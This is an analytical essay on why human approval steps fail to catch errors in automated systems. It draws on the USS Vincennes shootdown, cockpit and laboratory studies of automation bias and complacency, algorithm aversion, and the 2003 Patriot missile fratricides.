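Critics cited in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* put more of the blame on the equipment, saying that Aegis had never been adequately tested and suited the open ocean better than the crowded Gulf. Fogarty partly agreed, writing that the Navy had designed its means of identifying aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Crowe, too, wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The finding that Aegis worked well is therefore convincing for its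 radar and computers but less so for its displays.

The crew's training is also open to criticism. They had practised finding a hostile aircraft among commercial flights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. But in an exercise near the Philippines that May, they had identified aircraft mainly by a coded signal that only friendly forces send, and that signal can't distinguish an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter. The Navy had sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so it missed two exercises meant to prepare crews for the region. The ship had never been in combat before 3 July.

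Rogers had also moved the most experienced air-defence officer to the adviser's seat and given that officer's usual post to someone with much less experience. Crist thought this removed a second check on the information from the operators.

The most serious criticism of Rogers is that he created much of the time pressure. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that the cruiser had spent half an hour heading towards the gunboats at top speed and had crossed into Iranian waters by about 9:40. Crowe told Congress in 1992 that the boats had turned towards the Vincennes at 9:42, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire on them. Rogers said he had gone north to protect the helicopter and denied entering Iranian waters, but both Fogarty's findings and Crowe's testimony contradict that denial.

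Carlson wrote that officers in the area already called the ship "Robo Cruiser" because of its aggressive behaviour. Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, describes film from that day showing members of the crew cheering and shouting. Rogers's aggressiveness helps to explain why the crew had so little time to find their mistake, but not why they reported that a climbing aircraft was diving.

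### Why nobody stopped the launch

The Vincennes's advanced air-defence system, Aegis, had not recommended firing or identified an F-14, so the case does not fit automation bias well. The operator's trust in the Mode II reading fits better, since a device did display it. But the signal was probably real, and the operator attached it to the wrong aircraft even though the main computer showed only the civilian code.

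Carlson's silence came closer to automation bias, because he assumed that a ship with better equipment must know more. But he was trusting its crew as well as its machines. Cockpit and laboratory experiments provide much better evidence of the bias. In the Patriot missile failures of 2003, unlike on the Vincennes, the automated system misidentified friendly aircraft.

The Vincennes case is good evidence that a final human decision does not guarantee that an error is corrected, because people introduced the error and later approvals did not remove it. Rogers asked the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to approve the engagement, and Less agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Less could have refused, but his flagship had no usable real-time data link to the Vincennes, so his only evidence about the aircraft was what the ship reported.

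Aegis had its own approval steps. An operator asked more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar to the target, and the system blocked each request because the inexperienced air-defence officer had not completed the authorisation. That officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and found the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key. These steps ensured that the right people consented in the right order, but could not reveal that the target was an airliner.

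Rogers ran the ship's air defence by what the Navy calls "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless the captain objects. Firing missiles still required the captain's decision, but Rogers based that decision on his subordinates' account of the aircraft while the data themselves were on a readout nearby.

There was too little time for a proper discussion, but the adviser could have checked the altitude in a second or two. He did not check because he trusted the people reporting the dive and expected an F-14 to dive. Crowe recommended that in future a senior air-defence officer should confirm any important report, especially one that changes the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fires. This rule would make officers check a report even when they have no reason to doubt it.

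## Cockpit and laboratory experiments on trusting automated advice

On the Vincennes, the computer had the right data and people misreported it. Psychologists who study trust in automation usually test the reverse, in which an automated aid is wrong or silent while correct readings are on the same screen. Because they plant the errors, they can calculate a catch rate, which was not possible in the military cases.

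Most of the early experiments used simple flight simulators. Some of the automated aids handled a task alone while a person supervised, and others recommended an action that the person then carried out or ignored. Neither kind waited for approval in the strict sense, but ignoring a wrong recommendation has the same effect as vetoing it, so the results bear fairly directly on approval steps.

### Supervising an aid that fails at a steady rate

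*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at noticing an automated aid's failures. Forty people took part in its two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the main experiment in more detail.

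In that experiment, 24 adults had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps, and supervise an aid that watched four gauges, all at the same time. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the aid detected one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press a key.

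Some participants had a steady aid, which caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, the aid alternated between 14 and 9. After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating aid were catching more than 80% of its failures, while people with a steady aid still missed most of the failures the other group noticed. The gap was clear by the second block and then grew. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the aid off to simulate a breakdown. The people who had used a steady aid then improved, but they still did worse than the others.

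People supervised a steady aid that missed seven malfunctions in every block about as badly as one that missed two. This does not fit well with the simple idea that complacency comes from a good record, because the poorer aid missed almost half of all malfunctions. The researchers suggested that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter afterwards reinforces that view. But the whole experiment had only 24 people, so the comparison between the two steady aids could easily have missed a real difference.

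Two features of the set-up probably made the neglect worse. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, although they also said that the aid was imperfect and that participants had to catch what it missed. The computer also gave feedback only on correct responses. If a participant missed a malfunction, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so someone who had stopped looking got little evidence that this was a mistake. Many real approval steps have the same problem, since a reviewer who approves a bad action may not find out for months, if ever.

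Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the aid's reliability stayed constant. People could catch the failures, so those who missed them while doing other tasks were apparently looking elsewhere.

### Students with and without an aid

That experiment compared different aids with each other, so it could not show whether people would have done better with no aid. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the full results.

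Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft through eight trials of about eight minutes each. They had to follow a target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid stayed silent during six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

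Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41%), while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%). The scoring was equally generous to both groups, because any button press counted as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button.

Commission errors were even more common. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%, although they could have seen that each was wrong by glancing at a gauge or the map. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

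Viewed as an approval step, these students had a catch rate of 35%. They responded correctly to 83 of the 88 correct directives, so their false veto rate was at most about 6%, and some of the other five responses were probably slips rather than vetoes. Together, these figures give an approval rate of about 92%.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing 82% on average when its directives were right 94% of the time. They followed most of the wrong directives even though they believed that nearly one in five was wrong. General distrust of a machine evidently does not make people check a particular piece of advice.

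Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong or silent. Each failure of the aid lost them roughly four times as many correct responses as each piece of correct advice gained. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the events lost were engine fires and the events gained were routine radio calls, an aid could raise the total score and still make flying more dangerous.

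### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, because students have no training in reading instruments and little reason to care about a simulated aircraft.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that alerts crews to engine trouble gave a false fire warning. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would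 be safer to leave the engine running.

So the pilots knew the correct rule and did not apply it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to recall seeing expected signs that had not been there. The crew of the Vincennes had likewise remembered a dive that never happened. Such false memories make it harder to find out later how carefully a reviewer checked, because the reviewer may sincerely report evidence that did not exist.

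Every pilot in the false fire warning trial had the alerting system, so the trial alone cannot show how many would have shut down the engine on other grounds. Pilots also expect emergencies in a simulator, which might make them quicker to believe an alarm. Aviation Today reports a separate experiment that had a comparison group. In that experiment, 25% of the pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. Automation seems to have made a shutdown much more likely, but some pilots shut down an engine without it.

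### A second person, a warning and a sense of responsibility

The obvious remedy is to add a second person. If one person misses 31% of problems, two people watching independently would both miss the same problem only about 10% of the time. Skitka tested this on a shorter version of the same flying task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

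The pairs did no better than the people who worked alone, on either kind of error. One possible reason is "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort when others share the job. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in groups of three to watch a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people watching alone. The division of work within the pairs may also have mattered, because the pilot pressed all the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to monitor. A second reviewer with nothing else to do might have been more useful.

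A parallel NASA experiment also found automation bias in crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

The same student experiment tested three kinds of instruction. One group heard that they could check the aid against the gauges and the map. A second heard that they must check every directive. The third heard the same instruction as the second and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

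| Experiment and condition | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no aid | 3% | not possible |
| First experiment, with aid | 41% | 65% |
| Second experiment, told they could check | 31% across all three groups | 64% |
| Second experiment, told they must check | 31% across all three groups | 55% |
| Second experiment, told about automation bias | 31% across all three groups | 43% |

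Only the explanation of automation bias clearly helped. It cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, raising the catch rate for wrong directives from 36% to 57%. Neither the order to check everything nor the word "Verify" had a reliable effect. "Verify" appeared beside both right and wrong directives, so people could not use it to tell which ones needed attention.

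None of the instructions reduced omission errors, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeat in the version they published in 2000. The difference makes sense because a wrong directive gives a person a definite claim to check at a definite moment, and training can supply the habit of checking it. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts the person to look, so they would have to watch everything constantly. An approval request is more like a directive, so the training result is encouraging for approval steps. But the lack of improvement in omission errors suggests that approval steps do little about dangers that never lead to a request.

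Kahn and colleagues recommend training as one remedy for automation bias. These figures only partly support this recommendation, because students who had just heard about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The experiment also did not measure whether the benefit lasted beyond the session. Exposure to real failures may work better than a lecture. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience an aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

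The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data after the experiment. It may just mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

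Perhaps the students had more room to improve. Professional pilots already answer for every flight, so an experimenter's demand for accountability may add little. Work on hiring also suggests that reminding people of their responsibility is not enough. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing to users of an AI tool that the final hiring decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings of a candidate on several factors, instead of a single overall score, did. The separate ratings gave users something to check.

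### The attention account

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, argues that complacency and automation bias have a common cause in how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, or the person misses the errors, the reduced attention seems justified and the person checks even less.

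The account explains why people in the gauge experiment caught failures easily when they had nothing else to do, and why experts are affected too. Expertise helps a pilot interpret a gauge only after the pilot has looked at it, and experts also have limited attention. They may even have more reason to look away, having seen the system work thousands of times. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman reported the same effect in experienced air traffic controllers, who were better at detecting a conflict between two aircraft without an aid than with one that had failed to flag it.

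Even when people look at a reading that contradicts the machine, they sometimes don't take it in, or they take it in and decide that the machine must be right. Remedies that only make the evidence easier to see would not help in those cases.

Aviation Today reports social explanations from Skitka's group. People may loaf when they share a task with a computer, as they do with human colleagues, or they may treat the computer as an authority. The first student experiment offers some support, since participants who made more errors also tended to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. The social explanations are also compatible with the attention account, since someone who thinks a task belongs to the computer will probably look at it less.

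Checking less can be a sensible response to a reliable aid. Suppose that a check costs k, that the aid is wrong with probability p, and that an uncaught error costs L. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth making only when

p × L > k

If an aid is wrong once in 100 times, a ten-second check saves time on average when an error would waste more than about 17 minutes of work. If the aid is wrong once in 10,000 times, that threshold rises to about 28 hours, so checking every output would waste a lot of time on most office tasks. For an engine fire, L is so large that a check is worthwhile even when p is tiny.

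People do not know how often an aid fails and have to estimate it from experience, which is a poor guide to rare failures. If an aid fails on average once in every 1,000 uses, about 37% of people will see no failure in their first 1,000 uses. They have no personal reason to think that the aid ever fails, so they will be least attentive when it first does. A reviewer who looks careless may therefore be responding reasonably to everything they have seen. Planting errors for such a reviewer to find changes that experience, which telling them to be more careful does not do.

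This defence does not excuse everyone in the experiments. The students knew that the aid could be wrong, that the gauges were always right, and that a check took about a second. The people whose aid consistently missed seven of every 16 malfunctions had even more reason to check.

### People who reject good advice

Other experiments found that people can trust automated advice too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies in which people chose whether to stake their earnings on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts, while others watched the human, both or neither. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

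In an approval step, algorithm aversion would appear as a high false veto rate. It also supports Bainbridge's warning against artificially raising a computer's failure rate.

Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their judgments less accurate.

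The findings on automation bias and algorithm aversion conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed so much. Dietvorst and colleagues clearly showed people the model's errors, then asked for one deliberate choice about whom to rely on. The students in the flight simulator made dozens of quick decisions while steering, and following the aid was the easiest way to get through them. They also had an undeservedly low opinion of the aid, but acting on that opinion took effort every time. A reviewer could plausibly show both patterns, by complaining that a system is unreliable and then approving its requests unread when busy.

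Bahner and colleagues found clear evidence that people checked an aid's diagnoses too little, but only some of them made the commission error of following a false one, mainly those who had checked least. In Skitka's experiments, omission errors fell from 41% in the first to 31% in the second, perhaps because the second had sessions half as long. The commission error rate under the usual instructions was 65% in the first and 64% in the second, so that result is more reliable than the omission result, at least among students doing this task.

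### From simulators to real operators

The experiments are best at showing causes. Unlike accident investigations, they can separate the effect of automation from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Students were randomly assigned to work with or without the aid, so the aid must have caused the rise in missed events from 3% to 41%.

The percentages do not transfer to real work. The students took part for course credit, had very little time to learn the system, and faced no consequences if they missed a gauge. Real operators have more at stake and more skill, which should help them. But the students' aid failed on 12 of every 100 events, far more often than anyone would accept in an airliner. Other research suggests that people searching for targets miss a larger share of them as they become rarer, so real operators might miss a larger share of their aid's failures.

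The experimenters also made the right answer unusually clear by guaranteeing that the gauges were correct. In a real cockpit, a gauge can be broken, and a pilot who believes the computer over a single instrument may be choosing sensibly. Doctors who check advice from AI rarely have a perfectly reliable source to compare it with. Part of what counts as bias in the laboratory would be reasonable in those settings, though ignoring five separate fire indicators would not be.

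Sessions of an hour or two also can't test Bainbridge's worry that people lose the skills they need to take over. Parasuraman and colleagues tried a short version in another experiment with 24 young adults, in which a computer performed one of three tasks for ten minutes before the participants took it over again. They then performed that task about as well as before, but ten minutes is far too short for anyone to lose their skill with a joystick. During the automated period, they did better on some of the tasks they had kept.

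## Patriot missile batteries, 2003: allied aircraft shot down

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to the F-16. In the Patriot cases, the computer reported enemy missiles that did not exist and people accepted its reports, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread correct data.

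The Army classified its inquiry reports, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a summary of its findings. Britain published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the shootdowns, gives his view in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

### How a battery finds and engages a target

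A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit side by side at separate screens. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, one soldier, the tactical control officer, identifies targets and decides whether to engage them. The other, an assistant, helps identify targets and fires the missile. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

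The radar detects an object, and the computer uses the object's flight path and other characteristics to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. The officer then checks where a missile would land and whether the object could be friendly. Bertuccelli estimates that detection takes about 20 seconds, the officer's checks 10 to 60 seconds, and preparing a launcher another 20.

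An aircraft identifies itself as friendly mainly through its transponder, which answers a coded query in a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer either.

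Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator consents, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator objects. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

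That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews had to defend against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each step of the engagement. According to Hawley, the Army was very pleased with automatic mode after the war and relied on it too much, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly fired on friendly aircraft.

### 23 March: the RAF Tornado

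At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of RAF Tornados was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the aircraft's flight path as it began its descent met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The display showed the battery's crew a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They checked for a friend-or-foe identification (IFF) signal, got no answer and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

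The crew's query added less evidence than it seemed to, because the computer already counted the lack of an IFF answer as a sign of a hostile missile. One broken transponder could therefore mislead both the computer and the people checking it.

The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before the engines started, and it had worked. The inquiry concluded that the transponder later developed a fault, most likely a power failure, without any warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded, so it could not query the aircraft in that mode.

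The battery was also unusually isolated. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence reports that knowing more about the surrounding air traffic would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

The crew had about one minute to act according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Perhaps they had a minute and used only part of it, though neither source offers that explanation. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the crew could not know this, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them.

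Sources also disagree about the firing mode. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator approved the launch. Bertuccelli reports a belief that both shootdowns happened in automatic mode. The British summary calls the battery "autonomous", meaning only that it was operating apart from its headquarters. It describes a crew deciding whether to engage and then launching, which fits Scharre's version better. If that version is right, the Tornado shootdown is a clear case of an approval step that failed.

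The crew did not need anyone else's permission to fire, and the inquiry found that they had followed the rules for self-defence. It criticised those rules for failing to protect friendly aircraft. It also found the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles far too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq might have.

### 25 March: the F-16 that fired on a Patriot

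Two days later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The missile destroyed the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but killed nobody.

The public accounts omit most of what we would need to judge the battery's crew, including how the computer had classified the F-16, which firing mode was on, and whether the crew intended to fire. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, but Hawley does not date the order, so it is unclear whether it applied to this battery yet.

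An approval step before launch would not have prevented this incident, because the battery's radar lock provoked the attack and the battery launched nothing. The pilot's automated warning correctly indicated that a radar had locked on, but it could not show whose radar it was, so the pilot guessed.

### 2 April: the Navy F/A-18

The standby order let the Patriot computer stay in automatic mode but kept it from firing until someone switched a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. The order in effect added an approval step, but a poor one, because the person switching the launcher was not approving a particular target. Once a launcher was ready, the computer could fire at whatever it had classified as a threat.

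Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad passed near Karbala, where Patriot crews had been told to expect missiles with chemical warheads. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had recently written home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that an early-warning aircraft was tracking the two jets as friendly. The Patriot system was tracking them as unknown, and its operators did not connect the two sets of tracks. The system then classified White's jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

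The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the next few seconds, based on a summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported a missile to the battalion command post, which also marked the track as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then detected a missile heading toward it. The matching reports made the crews at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident". But the two batteries used the same kind of equipment, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, as was the agreement among the three command posts in November 1979.

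The officer in charge at the command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, this officer only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Patriot fired within seconds and killed White. By Hawley's account, nobody consciously approved the launch, but The Washington Post reports that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles.

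Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had been embedded with the same battalion, adds in the investigation *Blue On Blue* that soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying as slowly as an aircraft. The missiles launched before anyone did. CNA also faults the operator for giving the order without examining the track.

But checking the speed might not have helped. Hawley now thinks radar interference created the track and there was no real object behind it. Such a track might have shown the speed of a missile. On this account, the Patriot missile searched for a target that was not there and found White's jet nearby. Ten years before giving this account, Hawley had reported, like CNA, that Patriot had misclassified the jet itself. According to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct the event.

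An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the officer was apparently never reprimanded.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. This protected allied aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the false veto rate against real missiles could have been close to 100%. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

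### Crews that held their fire

Patriot crews also stopped some of the system's errors. Before the invasion, Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre when the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile appeared. An employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

Unnamed sources told Riggs about two more cases. On the night White died, the display at a battery about 100 miles to the south began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the pilot survived. They had more time because they were farther from the front. The next day, the display at the battery that had shot down White's jet showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The officers had lost contact with the command post and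 had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

These accounts are less reliable than an inquiry's findings, and the people giving them had a motive to describe their own units as careful. Still, they fit what Riggs saw firsthand. The battalion's soldiers had repeatedly seen false missiles appear before the war and had complained to Raytheon about them. Before a neighbouring battery shot down its first real Iraqi missile, one of its soldiers wondered whether the missile was real.

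The crews may not have trusted Patriot blindly. People who already knew about false tracks believed that the symbol for White's jet was a real missile, partly because it did not look like the false tracks they had seen. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the same missile, and it came with a launch point and a predicted impact point.

### What the 18% figure measures

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements during the invasion destroyed allied aircraft. Hawley calls this 18% rate of fratricide (killing one's own or allied forces by mistake) unacceptable. With only 11 engagements, the rate is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

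The figure is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target, not an allied pilot's risk of being shot down. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down an aircraft on roughly one in every 20,000. The Defense Science Board points out that with about 60 batteries in the field, Patriot had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could cause several deaths.

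Both figures can be true because enemy missiles were rare. Patriot engaged nine, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. Had it engaged 200 missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share of wrong engagements would have been 1%. An automatic mode designed for heavy missile attacks can therefore have a low error rate per aircraft but a worrying share of wrong targets in a war with few missiles.

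The 18% also doesn't give the crews' catch rate, which depends on how many false targets they could have fired on and didn't. Riggs refers to hundreds of false missile tracks. If crews could have engaged even 100 of them, two launches would mean a catch rate of 98%. That figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because many of the false tracks probably vanished or never qualified for engagement.

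The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the ninth engagement was probably a success too. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board conceded that they were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. According to the Arms Control Association, Patriot shot down none of Iraq's cruise missiles, which can look like aircraft on radar.

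Bertuccelli estimates that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while firing by mistake would kill fewer than ten. A crew that believed this could reasonably fire on a doubtful target. The argument is weaker when checking the target takes only a few seconds, because the crew can then often avoid both mistakes.

### The Board's shortfalls and the laboratory's recommendations

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's way of operating was also poorly suited to the war, because it was largely automatic and crews had learned to trust the software.

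The Board recommended fixing Mode 4, improving the exchange of information, giving operators more control and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. CNA reports that planners had decided against such corridors before White's flight, and the British inquiry thought that the Tornado might have taken another route if planners had considered where the Patriots were. These planning decisions were chances to prevent the shootdowns long before any crew had to decide under pressure.

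The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, studied the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence centre. Vane was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". In October 2004 the laboratory recommended that the Army rethink how it divided work between crews and computers, so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and reconsider how much expertise the job required.

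### Does poor training make a system automatic?

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. Patriot's operators have to decide when the computer is wrong, which requires a thorough understanding of both the system and the situation in the air. Without that understanding, they have no basis for disagreeing with the computer, so they approve what it proposes.

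In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) therefore treat an operator's presence as insufficient for human control. They count a firing decision as under human control only if it comes from conscious problem solving, which excludes cases where a soldier presses the button in uncritical agreement with the computer.

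The Army's own inquiry supports the claim that training was poor. Hawley quotes its criticism of "rote drills" and its conclusion that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. After 1991 the Army had reduced the training and experience of its crews, and it often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an Army investigator later told him that it had predicted everything that happened in 2003. This supports the argument, though a general warning about overtrust would fit many accidents.

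Inadequate training explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. An officer who understood automatic mode well would have known that "ready" meant "fire". But the design also made the mistake easy, because an order that sounded like a preparation launched a missile. If Patriot had required consent for each target, the order alone would not have done so.

The failed identification equipment explains the Tornado's loss better than the Patriot crew's training does. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 response would have prevented the misclassification and the engagement, so a working transponder would have saved the aircraft however badly trained the crew were. Without that response or a wider view of the air traffic, even experts would have had little evidence that the computer's classification was wrong. They might have known to wait for the flight path to change,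 but waiting would have meant risking their lives.

The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as fully trained, but criticised their training for concentrating on generic threats and neglecting both the situation in Iraq and the recognition of false alarms. Crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so more of the same training could have made them faster at firing on the Tornado. Doctrine is hard to separate from training here because crews practise following the doctrine.

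Better communications would probably have helped both aircraft, but only if they gave the Patriot crews different evidence. The early-warning aircraft's data would have shown that the F/A-18s were friendly. The links between the batteries and their command post worked, but they spread the same error and made everyone more confident in it.

Training alone also does not easily explain why some crews held their fire. The crew to the south probably had much the same training as the one that fired, but more time. The crew that ignored 15 tracks the next day had the same training as the day before, but had just seen the system cause a death. If those reports are accurate, time and recent experience of failure can make a large difference without any new training. But ignoring everything on the display is not good judgement, and that crew would have been no use against a real missile.

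The best evidence for Hawley's view comes from a later test of new Patriot software designed to correct many of the problems of 2003. Before the test, researchers from the laboratory saw crews complete their training without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, even with the new software, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent. But the test had no comparison group of expert crews, so it cannot show how many of the errors better training would have prevented.

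### What the Army changed

Some units kept their launchers on standby after the war. The Army then added a Weapon Safe feature, which the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes as a step back from full automation. Operators must explicitly consent before Patriot engages a target, which removes the hazard that led to the F/A-18 launch. The feature would not have protected the Tornado if the Patriot crew that shot it down was already in semi-automatic mode.

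The Army also added oversight of firing decisions above battery level. It now teaches crews about incidents like those of 2003 and how to question the computer's classifications. The commander of the RAF's combat aircraft recommended that Tornados have an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Training changed less. The laboratory demonstrated intensive practice aimed at building expertise, with good results, and units became able to buy extra training equipment. But the Armed Forces Journal reports little follow-up on the teaching method, which the researchers considered the most important part. The Pentagon's head of testing found that operating a later version of Patriot still required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

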